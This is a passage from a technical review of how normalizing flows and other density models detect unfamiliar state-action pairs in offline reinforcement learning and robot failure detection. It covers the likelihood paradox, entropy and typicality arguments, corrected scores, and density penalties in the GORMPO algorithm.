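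The coupling flow was the best detector on Hopper and Walker. The variational autoencoder was best on Half Cheetah, where it ranked near the top on every measure while the other models were inconsistent. The continuous flow was best on the medical data, with the others close behind. The diffusion model had the lowest AUROC on the three robot tasks.

Setting the thresholds caused as much trouble as estimating the densities. On the robot tasks, the kernel estimate often had a high AUROC but near-chance accuracy because its threshold was in the wrong place. The continuous flow flagged nearly all the shifted samples, but also about half of the clean ones. A first-percentile threshold should pass about 99 per cent of clean samples, so the clean test trajectories must have scored quite differently from the validation data. With only five trajectories per test set, one or two unusual ones could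 explain the difference, which is a good reason to calibrate on many whole trajectories.

On the medical data, the coupling flow's AUROC improved as μ grew, but its accuracy stayed roughly constant. Tumay and colleagues attribute the constant accuracy to the threshold, which flags 1 per cent of familiar samples by design. But if half of the test samples are clean, these false alarms lower accuracy by only half a percentage point, so they explain the result only if accuracy had levelled off just below 100 per cent.

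To find out why the diffusion model failed, Tumay and colleagues compared the noise it predicts for clean and shifted inputs. The two distributions were almost identical, with a KL divergence of 0.025. This is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge, because the overall distributions can match while individual samples still differ. The failure may also be due to the shortcut they used to compute the bound, which evaluates only some of about 1,000 noise levels.

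### Poor likelihood, good detection

The table shows the average log density that each model assigned to test data, in nats. Higher is better in principle.

| Data | Kernel | Autoencoder | Coupling flow | Diffusion | Continuous flow | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −0.4 | −5.8 | −258.4 | −355,134 | 8.0 | coupling flow |
| Half Cheetah | −2.9 | −5.2 | 6.6 | −71.5 | −32.9 | autoencoder |
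| Walker | −0.9 | −2.9 | 21.3 | −750,839 | 18.0 | coupling flow |
| Medical | −4.3 | −77.9 | −61.9 | −30,221 | −80.4 | continuous flow |

Tumay and colleagues warn that these values are not on a common scale. The diffusion figures are loose lower bounds. The kernel figures look too high to be normalised log densities. A Gaussian kernel with their bandwidth of 1 can't give a log density above −21 nats in 23 coordinates, so the walker's average of −0.9 probably leaves out a constant. This would not affect detection, since the constant shifts every score equally.

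Even between the two flows, likelihood is a poor predictor of detection performance. On the medical data, the coupling flow had the higher likelihood, but the continuous flow detected better. On the hopper, the coupling flow had a much lower likelihood than the continuous flow but was the best of all five detectors.

This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a few extreme values can dominate an average. In the earlier example, 99 per cent of clean hopper pairs have a log density of 8, and extreme outliers pull the average down to −258. If all the shifted pairs lie at −50, the AUROC is still 0.99. A percentile threshold, however, fails when there are too many outliers. If 2 per cent of the clean pairs averaged −13,300, the overall average would be the same and the AUROC would still be 0.98, but the first percentile would lie among the outliers and the alarm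 would miss every shifted pair.

The flow's poor likelihood and its good detection may have the same cause. If the hopper data lie very close to a surface, the trained flow's density drops steeply away from it. A clean pair slightly off the surface then gets a very low density, and so does nearly every shifted pair. Tumay and colleagues instead note that the hopper and walker data have many outliers around the main clusters, and suggest that explicit densities capture these heavy tails better than lower bounds do. But the continuous flow also computes an explicit density, and it ranked only in the middle on the robot tasks.

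### What shifted data can show

Adding the same offset μ to every coordinate is an easy test for a density model. An offset of 0.5 moves a pair by 0.5 × √14, or 1.9, in the hopper's space and by 4.3 in the medical one, so the same μ is not equally difficult to detect in both. The shift can also push values outside their physical range. For example, a recorded torque of 0.8 becomes 1.3, which is more than the motor can supply, and a simple range check would catch it.

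Mittag and colleagues show how much detection depends on the kind of fault. They ran their eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight state coordinates and four engine actions. They fitted the detectors on 30 clean episodes and tested them on 20 episodes of each fault. None of the detectors was a flow, although one was a kernel density estimate. The table gives the AUROC of the best detector for each fault.

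| Fault | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | 0.999 |
| Sensor values shuffled over time | 0.999 |
| Sensor values dropping to zero | 0.998 |
| Abrupt shift of all sensor values | 0.997 |
| Stronger response of the craft to all actions | 0.927 |
| Stuck engine control | 0.919 |
| Slowly growing change in the dynamics | 0.869 |
| Sensor readings that arrive late | 0.697 |
| Changed response to the main engine only | 0.636 |

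The abrupt shift is the fault most like the test of Tumay and colleagues, and the kernel density estimate detected it best. A density over states cannot detect late readings, because each one is a genuine state from up to ten steps earlier. A joint density might detect that the action no longer fits the state, but the mismatch will be small if the policy changes its actions slowly. The transition density is the natural test for a changed response to one engine, and the best detector for that fault was indeed an ensemble of dynamics models that scored prediction errors.

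The ranking of the five density models is also uncertain because it comes from only four datasets. In *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger comparison on 40 tables of ordinary data and tuned every method equally. Flows, including RealNVP, finished in the upper half, behind two older methods. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around familiar data, did best when the tuning data included known anomalies, and distance to the nearest neighbours did best when they did not. Most differences in rank were not statistically significant, and the researchers estimated that they would need another 51 datasets to separate the support vector machine from a variational autoencoder. Flows did relatively better without known anomalies for tuning, which is the usual situation for a new robot.

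### Failures of real robots

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested flows on failures that robots produced themselves while running policies that imitate human demonstrations. Four tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg, were simulated. In two others, a real two-armed robot had to fold a towel or clean up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through the simulated tasks. For the real robot, they crumpled the towel to be folded and put a spatula beside it, or swapped the usual cleaning towel for a green one.

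Xu and colleagues derived two scores from one continuous flow over observations, which combine image features with the robot's own state. The first is the log density. The second, logpZO, is the squared distance from the origin of the point reached by taking a single step from the observation towards latent space. It leaves out the determinant, so it is not the log density of the observation and can rank familiar observations wrongly. Xu and colleagues still expected logpZO to work better, because the determinant is hard to estimate with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and observations in the real tasks had 4,176 and 6,732 coordinates.

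The alarm threshold can vary over the course of a task. One set of successful runs gives the average score at each time step, and a second set shows how far normal runs deviate from that average. A percentile of these deviations sets the width of the band around the average. A time-varying threshold suits towel folding, where the tenth second of every run involves roughly the same movement. It would help less with walking, where the timing of strides varies between runs.

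In simulation, the logpZO score ranked among the top three of nine methods in 11 of 16 comparisons. On the real robot, it ranked among the top three of eight methods in 9 of 12 comparisons, as Xu and colleagues left out one method that was too slow. Random network distillation came closest, with 10 of 16 and 8 of 12. It trains one network to imitate another that has fixed random weights, and the imitation is poor on unfamiliar inputs. Because this method doesn't estimate a density, the results support learned scores in general more than they support flows. The experiment also doesn't test a joint density of states and actions, because neither flow score used the action.

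Using the best score for each task, balanced accuracy was moderate, averaging about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score was chosen after the test. The alarms often came at sensible moments, such as when the nut slipped from the gripper. Computing logpZO took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step, which is fast enough for folding towels but four to five times as long as the walker's time step.

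False alarms rose sharply when conditions changed on the real robot. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, some methods flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so the alarms were partly justified. Recalibrating in each new setting helped, but it requires successful runs from that setting, which nobody may have foreseen.

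The samples on the real robot were also small. In one test with the green towel, the policy failed in two of 20 runs, so detecting or missing one failure changes the balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points. Five of the eight hardware thresholds had their width set using 12 to 18 successful runs, too few for a conformal guarantee at 5 per cent. With 13 runs, the best possible guarantee is 1 in 14, or about 7 per cent.

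Later work has adopted logpZO as a baseline. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares it with other scores using the same runs and conformal procedure. The surgical study also includes it, and tests each real task on ten failed runs per type of failure and 20 successful runs. Twenty successful runs are too few to check a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, because a detector with a true rate of 10 per cent would still give at most one false alarm, or 5 per cent, in about 39 per cent of such tests.

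Some newer tests include failures in which each part of the scene looks normal on its own. *RC-NF* (2026) trains a flow conditioned on the robot's state. In one of its test cases, an object is in a normal position but the robot's state does not match it. In another, the arm moves towards the wrong compartment. A density over single objects or single states would be unlikely to detect either failure.

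A detector that learns one set of failures well may miss others. *RoboVAD* (2026), a benchmark with 1,570 labelled anomalies in videos of robot arms, tests detectors on tasks and types of anomaly that were absent from their training. Several methods that did well on familiar tasks did considerably worse when either the task or the type of anomaly changed. An alarm tuned on a walker's stumbles should therefore also be tested on another kind of fault, such as a loose joint or a delayed sensor reading, before anyone relies on it.

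## Why unfamiliar inputs can receive high density

A density alarm works only if unfamiliar inputs fall where the flow's density is low. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that this can fail for images. Their flows, trained on a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles called CIFAR-10, gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 itself. Researchers call this the likelihood paradox. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, measured an AUROC of 0.026 for this pair, so a random house number scored as more familiar than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 97 per cent of the time. Flagging high density instead would not solve the problem, because the low-density alarm works when the two collections are swapped, and a flow trained on the house numbers detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.997.

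Whether a walker's state-action pairs can show the same paradox depends on what causes it.

### Predicting one part of an input from another

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) gave an early explanation in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They examined the individual layers of flows, including a flow that was trained on pictures of clothing but gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits. Large scales in a coupling layer add to the log density, but they also push the latent point away from the origin unless the shift first cancels most of the coordinate's value. Maximising likelihood therefore trains the layer to predict the coordinates it transforms from the ones it copies, and an input gets a high likelihood whenever these predictions are accurate.

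In many image flows, the copied and transformed pixels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. The flow can then predict each transformed pixel's colour well from its copied neighbours in almost any picture. These predictions are most accurate in large areas of even colour, so simple pictures can receive higher density than the training data.

Small gains in log density at each coordinate add up over a whole image. Suppose a layer scales its prediction errors to a standard deviation of 1 on the training data, and the errors on a new set of images are half as large. Each coordinate's log density then rises by ½(1 − ¼), or 0.375 nats, on average. If this happens in all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, the total gain is 1,152 nats.

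Kirichenko and colleagues also found a mechanism that doesn't depend on neighbouring pixels. They replaced the checkerboard mask with a split into top and bottom halves. The first layer predicted the hidden half poorly, as expected, but later layers reconstructed it almost perfectly, even for digits, which were absent from the training data. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. A flow over joint angles and torques could learn to pass information between layers in the same way.

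Kirichenko and colleagues found that the flows could distinguish the image sets when trained explicitly to do so. Maximum likelihood alone doesn't require this, because many ways of distributing the probability that a flow leaves outside the data give the same training likelihood. The architecture therefore largely determines where that probability goes. Narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers improved the detection of digits.

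The effect also occurs with non-image data. De Bruin (2024), in *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior*, trained a plain coupling flow on Gaussian data with a known density and tested it on nearly 300 other distributions. Some of them received abnormally high likelihoods. As the test distributions moved further from the training data, their likelihoods also tended to become more like those of the training data, which makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect by likelihood.

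### The entropy decomposition

A flawless model can produce the paradox too. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs, Q the distribution of unfamiliar ones, and p the model's density. The entropy H(P) is minus the average log density of P under its own true density, so it is high when P is spread out and low when P is concentrated. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log density of any set of inputs into a KL divergence and an entropy:

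E_P[log p] = −KL(P ‖ p) − H(P).

Subtracting the same expression for Q gives the average advantage of familiar inputs over unfamiliar ones:

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P).

The alarm works only if this difference is positive. KL(Q ‖ p) increases the difference, and it grows as the unfamiliar inputs depart from the model's distribution. KL(P ‖ p), the model's error on familiar data, reduces the difference and is zero for a perfect model. The entropy difference H(Q) − H(P) can have either sign. If the unfamiliar inputs are much more concentrated than the familiar ones, it can be negative enough to make the whole difference negative.

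For example, suppose the familiar data follow a standard Gaussian in 23 dimensions and the model matches that density exactly. The unfamiliar inputs have the same mean but half the standard deviation in every coordinate.

| Term | Value in nats |
|---|---|
| KL(Q ‖ p) | 7.3 |
| KL(P ‖ p) | 0 |
| H(Q) | 16.7 |
| H(P) | 32.6 |

The sum is 7.3 − 0 + 16.7 − 32.6 = −8.6, so the unfamiliar inputs score 8.6 nats higher on average. This is the earlier gain of 0.375 nats per coordinate multiplied by 23 coordinates. The AUROC is about 0.001.

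When a robot's data has half the usual spread, every angle, velocity and torque stays closer to its mean. A robot that has stalled upright could produce such readings, as could a fault that replaces each sensor value with its long-run average. If all 23 coordinates equal their means, the log density is −21.1, which is the model's maximum and 11.5 nats above the average for familiar data.

Unfamiliar inputs can also score higher on average when their centre differs from that of the familiar data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, derive the condition for two Gaussians with equal spread in all directions. The squared distance between the means must be less than d(σ_P² − σ_Q²), where d is the number of coordinates and σ_P and σ_Q are the standard deviations of the familiar and unfamiliar data. In the 23-dimensional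 example the limit is 17.25, so the mean of every coordinate could move by up to 0.87 standard deviations and unfamiliar inputs would still score higher on average.

The 23-dimensional Gaussian example describes a real walker's gait less well than it describes random variation around that gait, such as sensor noise or random torques that a behaviour policy added to explore. A steady gait forms a loop, and the mean of its coordinates lies inside that loop, where there are no recordings. A well-fitted flow should give a low density there, although false density between behaviours can partly fill the gap.

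Offline reinforcement learning often removes that variation by training a deterministic policy. Suppose the recorded torques vary around a preferred action with independent Gaussian noise. If a new policy always chooses the preferred action, the log density of its actions is higher than the recorded average by half a nat per torque, or 3 nats for six torques. The joint log density can therefore look normal in states whose own log density is 3 nats lower than usual.

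Low-entropy data have the opposite effect. Recordings of a deterministic controller, for example, have very low entropy, and almost any fault that adds noise raises it. The difference H(Q) − H(P) is then positive, which makes the fault easier to detect. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem caution that their formula doesn't apply directly to models of data that lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, but it does apply once the data include a little noise.

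### Typical sets and two-sided tests

Samples from a high-dimensional distribution can be very rare near its point of highest density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, cite the standard result that most of a D-dimensional standard Gaussian lies close to a sphere of radius √D. For D = 23, the radius is 4.8. The density is highest at the origin, but the region around it has so little volume that only about two samples in a trillion fall within distance 1 of it.

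A typical set contains the inputs whose log density is close to the average. For N inputs x₁, …, x_N, the condition is

|H(P) + (1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ)| ≤ ε,

where ε sets the tolerance. With a single input, this is a two-sided test that flags log densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low ones.

In the Gaussian example, a two-sided test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent flags inputs with log densities below −43.2 or above −25.8. It detects about 97 per cent of the inputs with half the spread, whereas a one-sided threshold at the first percentile, −42.0, detects almost none.

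Averaging the log density over several inputs makes the test more precise. The log density of one familiar pair has a standard deviation of 3.4 nats, while the average over 25 independent pairs has a standard deviation of 0.7. Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs seldom arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. This objection matters less for a robot, since a stuck sensor produces a long run of bad readings. But neighbouring time steps are not independent, so averaging over them helps less.

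The second threshold also makes the test less sensitive to low-density inputs. Half of the permitted false alarms now go to inputs with unusually high density, which may be the most regular strides, so the lower threshold has to move down. On 47 tables of ordinary data, Kim and colleagues found that the two-sided test reduced the average AUROC from 0.858 to 0.818 and clearly helped on only one table. The test also can't separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs when their log densities have the same distribution.

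### Density depends on the coordinates

A flow policy often computes an unbounded number u and then sends the torque a = tanh(u) to the motor. Both numbers describe the same command. If u has a standard Gaussian distribution, the change-of-variables formula gives these log densities:

| | u = 0, a = 0 | u = 2, a = 0.964 |
|---|---|---|
| Log density of u | −0.92 | −2.92 |
| Log density of a | −0.92 | −0.27 |

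The strong torque has the lower density of the two in u but the higher density in a. The hyperbolic tangent that maps u to a has a slope of only 0.07 at u = 2, so it squeezes the probability there into a narrow range of torques and makes the density about 14 times higher than it is in u.

A threshold on the density of u would therefore flag different actions from a threshold on the density of a. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the threshold on u flags torques beyond about ±0.988. At the same rate, only a fifth of the false alarms from the threshold on a are for extreme torques, those beyond about ±0.996. The other four-fifths are for torques within ±0.01, when the motor is at rest.

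Transformations that stretch some regions more than others, such as replacing a velocity with its logarithm or compressing a camera image with a neural network, can change how actions rank by density. A change of units doesn't affect the ranking.

### Would a perfect density be enough?

Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether a situation is anomalous should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it. They therefore propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector should classify a situation the same way under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. A density threshold fails this requirement even if the density is exactly right, because changing coordinates can change which points have low density.

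Le Lan and Dinh give the example of the cumulative-probability map, which Papamakarios and colleagues use to show what flows can represent. This map makes the density 1 everywhere, so no density threshold can separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A typicality test also fails, because every input has exactly the average log density. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to construct coordinates that give each point any chosen density by changing a single dimension. They conclude that a density can identify anomalies only when combined with assumptions about which coordinates are meaningful.

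One reply is that engineers choose coordinates with physical meanings, such as joint angles and torques, and equal distances in these are often roughly equally important. This is a reasonable defence of density alarms for robots, and it is consistent with the conclusion of Le Lan and Dinh, who want such assumptions stated openly. Where two coordinate systems seem equally sensible, such as u and a, it is worth computing the alarm in both and examining the actions for which the results differ.

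A density ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If p and r are two densities in the same coordinates, changing coordinates multiplies both by the same factor at each point, so log p(x) − log r(x) stays the same. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy term also cancels on average, which helps to explain why likelihood ratios have worked well in detection. But the ratio requires a reference density r, and the choice of r determines what counts as an anomaly. For the walker, r might come from recordings of many different behaviours, so that the ratio is low for pairs more typical of those behaviours than of normal walking. Training is another difficulty, since Freund and colleagues got poor ratios from flows they trained independently.

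Kim and colleagues cite Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) for a different explanation, that the paradox in images arises because models misestimate densities. If house numbers could never occur among CIFAR-10 photographs, their true density would be zero and a perfect model would detect them. If they are merely very rare, they could still have a high density within a tiny volume, like the points near the centre of the Gaussian. The image experiments can't settle this because nobody knows the true density of photographs. However, the layer-by-layer evidence from Kirichenko and colleagues suggests that imperfect models are a large part of the problem in practice.

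### How often it happens outside images

The best evidence on lower-dimensional data comes from Kim and colleagues, who used all 47 tables in ADBench, a public collection of anomaly-detection datasets. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns. They compared NICE, an early coupling flow whose layers shift coordinates without rescaling them, with 13 other detectors. They trained each detector on half of the normal rows, tested it on the other half and all the anomalies, and repeated the experiment ten times.

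The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the next-best method. The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, of yeast proteins, where it was 0.465. Eight of the other 13 detectors also scored below 0.5 on that dataset, so its anomalies are hard for any method to detect.

Kim and colleagues count a case as paradoxical only if most of the other detectors beat the flow and even the smallest winning margin is substantial. None of the 47 tables qualified. The criterion is lenient, because a single detector that narrowly beats the flow rules a table out, however far ahead the others are. But they also report much stronger evidence: no detector beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any table, whereas the gap on CIFAR-10 and house numbers can exceed 0.8.

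Kim and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that the paradox is rare than that the flow ranks first. They tried just two versions of the one-class support vector machine, which averaged only 0.656, although it led the comparison by Škvára and colleagues when known anomalies were available for tuning. When Kim and colleagues tuned every method separately for each table, the flow's lead over the second-best method shrank from 0.021 to 0.010.

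They offer two explanations for the difference from images. The first is that the data have fewer dimensions. If each unfamiliar coordinate has low enough entropy to favour the wrong order, the error adds up over coordinates, as in the 0.375-nat example. To test this, they reduced images to fewer components before training a flow. With CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. It was still below 0.5, as it was for the two similar pairs they tested. Thirty components are only a few more than the walker's 23 coordinates, so low dimension alone does not prevent the paradox.

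The other explanation is strong correlation between coordinates, which confines data to fewer effective dimensions. Kim and colleagues estimated the number of effective dimensions from the distances between neighbouring points. The estimate was at most 2 per cent of the number of coordinates for four image collections, and between 39 and 81 per cent for the tables given as examples. Of the 28 tables on which the flow did not rank first or second, 82 per cent had an estimate below half the number of coordinates. This is hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for the other 19 tables.

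The walker data has about as few coordinates as the tables, but they are strongly correlated, like the pixels in images. In a steady gait, one joint angle can predict another well. Kim and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to high-dimensional tables with strong correlations, such as genetic data. Their explanations do not settle the walker's case, where the correlations are strong but the dimension is low.

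The flow also detected four kinds of artificial anomaly in a table of satellite measurements, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 for each. One kind consisted of rows in which each value was normal but the usual relations between columns were missing. This result is encouraging for detecting robot states in which the joint angles no longer fit together. However, the anomalies spread the data out, removed its dependencies or moved it far away. None made the data more concentrated, which is the dangerous case according to the entropy decomposition.

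The robot results of Tumay and colleagues have the same gap, because they created unfamiliar state-action pairs by adding an offset and a little noise. A useful further test would be to halve the recorded variation around the walker's gait and check whether the alarm goes off.

### Corrected scores

Several methods adjust the likelihood to remove the paradox. Kim and Yoon compared them using the same type of flow. The table shows the AUROC for four of their ten pairs, with the familiar collection first. SVHN contains house numbers, CelebA celebrity faces, MNIST handwritten digits and FashionMNIST clothing.

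| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
| Likelihood and image complexity | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.991 | 0.341 |
| Typicality of log density | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.964 | 0.087 |
| Several statistics combined | 0.892 | 0.405 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
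| Likelihood after scaled noise | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first four corrections all fix the failure on the worst pair, but each does much worse than plain likelihood on at least one other pair. An engineer would therefore have to know what kind of anomaly to expect before choosing a correction.

Kim and Yoon proposed the scaled-noise method, which depends on image features. A network trained on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, converts each familiar image into a feature vector, which is stored. For a new image, the method finds the highest cosine similarity λ between its feature vector and any stored vector, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4(1 − λ) to the image, and computes the flow's log density for the result. Unfamiliar images get more noise, which raises their entropy and lowers their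 likelihood.

The last row of the table suggests that the flow contributes very little. Using λ directly as the score did at least as well on nine of the ten pairs. A version that discarded the image and gave the flow only the scaled noise also worked, with an AUROC of 0.994 on the first pair. In that version, the flow just converts the similarity into a likelihood.

Kim and Yoon answer with an experiment in which they replaced λ with random numbers that separated the two groups only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. With house numbers as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, adding the flow raised the AUROC to 0.816. But plain likelihood reaches 0.997 on these datasets, so adding the badly scaled noise made detection much worse than using likelihood alone. For the walker, the distance to the nearest recorded state-action pair could replace the image similarity, but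 we would again have to ask whether the flow adds anything.

An older remedy, which Cook and colleagues used in 2024, is to fit the flow to features instead of pixels. This also requires a suitable network. Their method worked well for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it scored 98.2 per cent at detecting close-up textures but only 72.5 per cent on photographs of places, where a simpler method based on the classifier's outputs scored 91.9 per cent. Using features removes much of the interference from pixel patterns, but subtle differences in content remain difficult to detect.

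Flow matching trains a continuous flow on straight lines between random noise and data, so a familiar input should follow a nearly straight path back to latent space. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) score how closely the direction of an input's path agrees with the straight line between its ends. The score uses no image features. They tested it on mispronounced speech sounds in recordings of 78 children, using a flow built to generate speech.

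On its own, the path score was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.516, compared with 0.641 for likelihood. It became useful only as a relative score, measured against the score from a different model or context. As relative scores, the path score reached 0.738 and likelihood reached 0.668, while the best conventional speech-recognition method reached 0.915. With a suitable comparison, the path score could be applied to a continuous flow over state-action pairs, but not to a coupling flow, which has no continuous path to measure. Cao and colleagues say the idea needs testing outside speech.

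For state vectors, the options that need no image features are therefore two-sided tests, likelihood ratios and, for continuous flows, path scores. None has been shown to outperform plain log density on robot data. Some low-entropy faults are also easy to catch without a flow. For example, if a joint sensor's readings normally vary within every stride, checking their variance over the last stride will reveal a frozen sensor.

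### Inputs found by search

The experiments so far measure how an alarm ranks unfamiliar inputs that arise by chance or from a fault. An optimiser instead searches many candidates and keeps those that score best, so rare errors in the density matter far more. Suppose one unfamiliar state-action pair in a million has a high density. This would have no visible effect on the AUROC, but a search over ten million unfamiliar candidates would find about ten such pairs on average.

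If the optimiser maximises the density itself, it moves towards the densest point. In the Gaussian example, that is the origin, where recorded pairs almost never lie. In a trained flow, it may be in a narrow spike or a region where the scales happen to be large. A flow is differentiable, so the optimiser can follow the gradient of the density, which makes the search easier.

Maximising reward subject to a minimum density is less extreme, but the optimiser can still use any region above the limit, including regions between behaviours where the flow wrongly assigns high density. A two-sided limit would also exclude the densest points, but it would still restrict only one number, leaving the walker's state-action pair free to vary in 22 other directions. If both the reward estimate and the density are wrong somewhere in the permitted region, the optimiser will tend to end up there.

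How easily an optimiser finds unfamiliar inputs with high density depends on the flow, the data and how much freedom the optimiser has. An optimiser that can change only the six torques, with the state coming from a real sensor, has fewer ways to exploit errors in the density than one that can also choose imagined states. An informative test of this risk is to run the optimiser against the density and then check in a simulator what the state-action pairs it finds do. A detection test on randomly altered recordings can't measure the risk.

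## Penalising low density while a policy is trained

During training, engineers can use the density to reduce the rewards that a dynamics model predicts for unfamiliar imagined steps, or to restrict the actions that the policy chooses in recorded states. A reward penalty also affects earlier decisions, because the value of an action includes the penalties that follow it. A walker can therefore learn to avoid a torque that leads to an unfamiliar posture several steps later. Restricting actions affects only the current choice, but it needs no dynamics model.

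### Lower rewards for imagined steps

Tumay and colleagues call their algorithm GORMPO, short for generative OOD-regularized model-based policy optimization. It first trains a dynamics model, a reward model and a density model on the recorded data. Policy training then repeats these steps:

1. Take a recorded state s and let the policy choose an action a.
2. Predict the next state s′ and the reward r with the learned models.
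3. Compute log p(s′, a) and from it a penalty u.
4. Store the imagined step with the reward r − Lu instead of r.
5. Continue from s′, usually for five steps in all.
6. Update the policy and its value function on a mixture of 5 per cent recorded and 95 per cent imagined steps.

The penalty is

u = tanh(max(T − log p(s′, a), 0)),

where T is the threshold, set at the first percentile of the validation log densities, and L is the weight of the penalty. Pairs above the threshold cost nothing. The table shows the cost of other pairs for L = 0.8.

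| Log density | u | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats below T | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 1 nat below T | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 3 nats below T | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| 30 nats below T | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The penalty is nearly constant beyond about three nats below the threshold, so a policy that is 30 nats below gains almost nothing by moving to five nats below. Tumay and colleagues bound the penalty because log densities from different models have very different scales. Their diffusion model averaged about −750,000 nats on the walker's test data, and a penalty proportional to that would outweigh every reward. On the medical data, a linear penalty also gave much lower rewards than the bounded one.

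Because the walker's reward includes its forward speed, the bounded penalty can be too small to offset an error in the dynamics model. Suppose the model overestimates the speed by one metre per second in some unfamiliar posture. The imagined step then gains 1 point from the error and loses at most 0.8 to the penalty, so the policy still receives at least 0.2 points more than it should.

### The return guarantee

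Tumay and colleagues prove that a policy's true return is at least

penalised return in the model − (γR·e_m + L·e_d + e_r) / (1 − γ).

Raising the penalised return therefore raises a floor under the true one. R is the largest possible return, and the three errors come from the theorem's assumptions:

- No reward is larger in size than some r_max, which makes R = r_max/(1 − γ).
- The reward model is off by at most e_r for any state and action.
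- The density model's log density is off by at most e_d for any next state and action.
- The dynamics model's error is at most C times the expected penalty, plus a remainder e_m. The penalty here uses the true density, and L equals γRC.

With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.8, a log-density error of one nat lowers the floor by 0.8/0.01, or 80. If no step earns more than 1 point, the largest possible return is only 100. Since u always lies between 0 and 1, replacing it with a random number in that range would also lower the floor by at most 80. One nat is a small error for a flow in 23 dimensions, yet with an error of that size the theorem's guarantee is no better than with random numbers.

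Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify the density assumption on their data, because the true density is unknown. They consider it satisfied in practice if the density model is expressive enough and fully trained. The assumption can't strictly hold for a walker. States with a knee bent past its mechanical stop have a true density of zero, and so a log density of minus infinity, but a flow with a Gaussian base gives every point some density.

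The weights in the experiments are also much smaller than the theorem requires. With rewards of up to 1 point, L = 0.8 implies C = 0.008. In the theorem, the dynamics model's error is twice the total variation distance, so predictions that are off by 10 per cent in some unfamiliar region have an error of 0.2. The penalty accounts for at most 0.008 of this, and the rest goes into e_m, which lowers the floor by about 1,900. Covering the whole error would require a weight of about 20.

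Another theorem compares the learned policy with the best policy that stays mostly in dense regions. A density error of one nat adds 320 points to the bound on the gap between them. The proofs give a reason to expect that a density penalty helps, but they are of little use for predicting how any particular policy will perform.

### Returns on three simulated robots

The robot experiments use D4RL, a standard collection of recorded control data. To make the data sparse, Tumay and colleagues deleted 40 to 48 per cent of the samples in one region, defined by action size and reward. They call this region unsafe, but they chose it from plots of the data, not from records of falls or damage. Scores are normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

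They added the penalty to two existing methods. MBPO trains on short imagined rollouts and has no penalty of its own. MOBILE also lowers the estimated value wherever an ensemble of dynamics models disagrees. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the results with MOBILE over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Density penalty | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
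| None | 104.0 ± 1.6 | 95.2 ± 24.5 | 116.0 ± 2.4 |
| Autoencoder | 106.0 ± 0.5 | 113.0 ± 0.5 | 117.0 ± 4.3 |
| Coupling flow | 104.6 ± 1.2 | 95.5 ± 29.8 | 118.0 ± 2.7 |
| Diffusion model | 103.0 ± 1.4 | 113.0 ± 0.6 | 117.0 ± 4.5 |
| Continuous flow | 104.8 ± 0.4 | 112.9 ± 0.6 | 49.2 ± 40.7 |

On the hopper, the coupling flow was the best at detecting altered data and the diffusion model the worst, but the policies trained with them ranked in the reverse order. A single bad training run may explain this reversal. Two runs scoring about 113 and one scoring about 61 would give the coupling flow's mean and spread, and one bad run could also explain the score without a density penalty.

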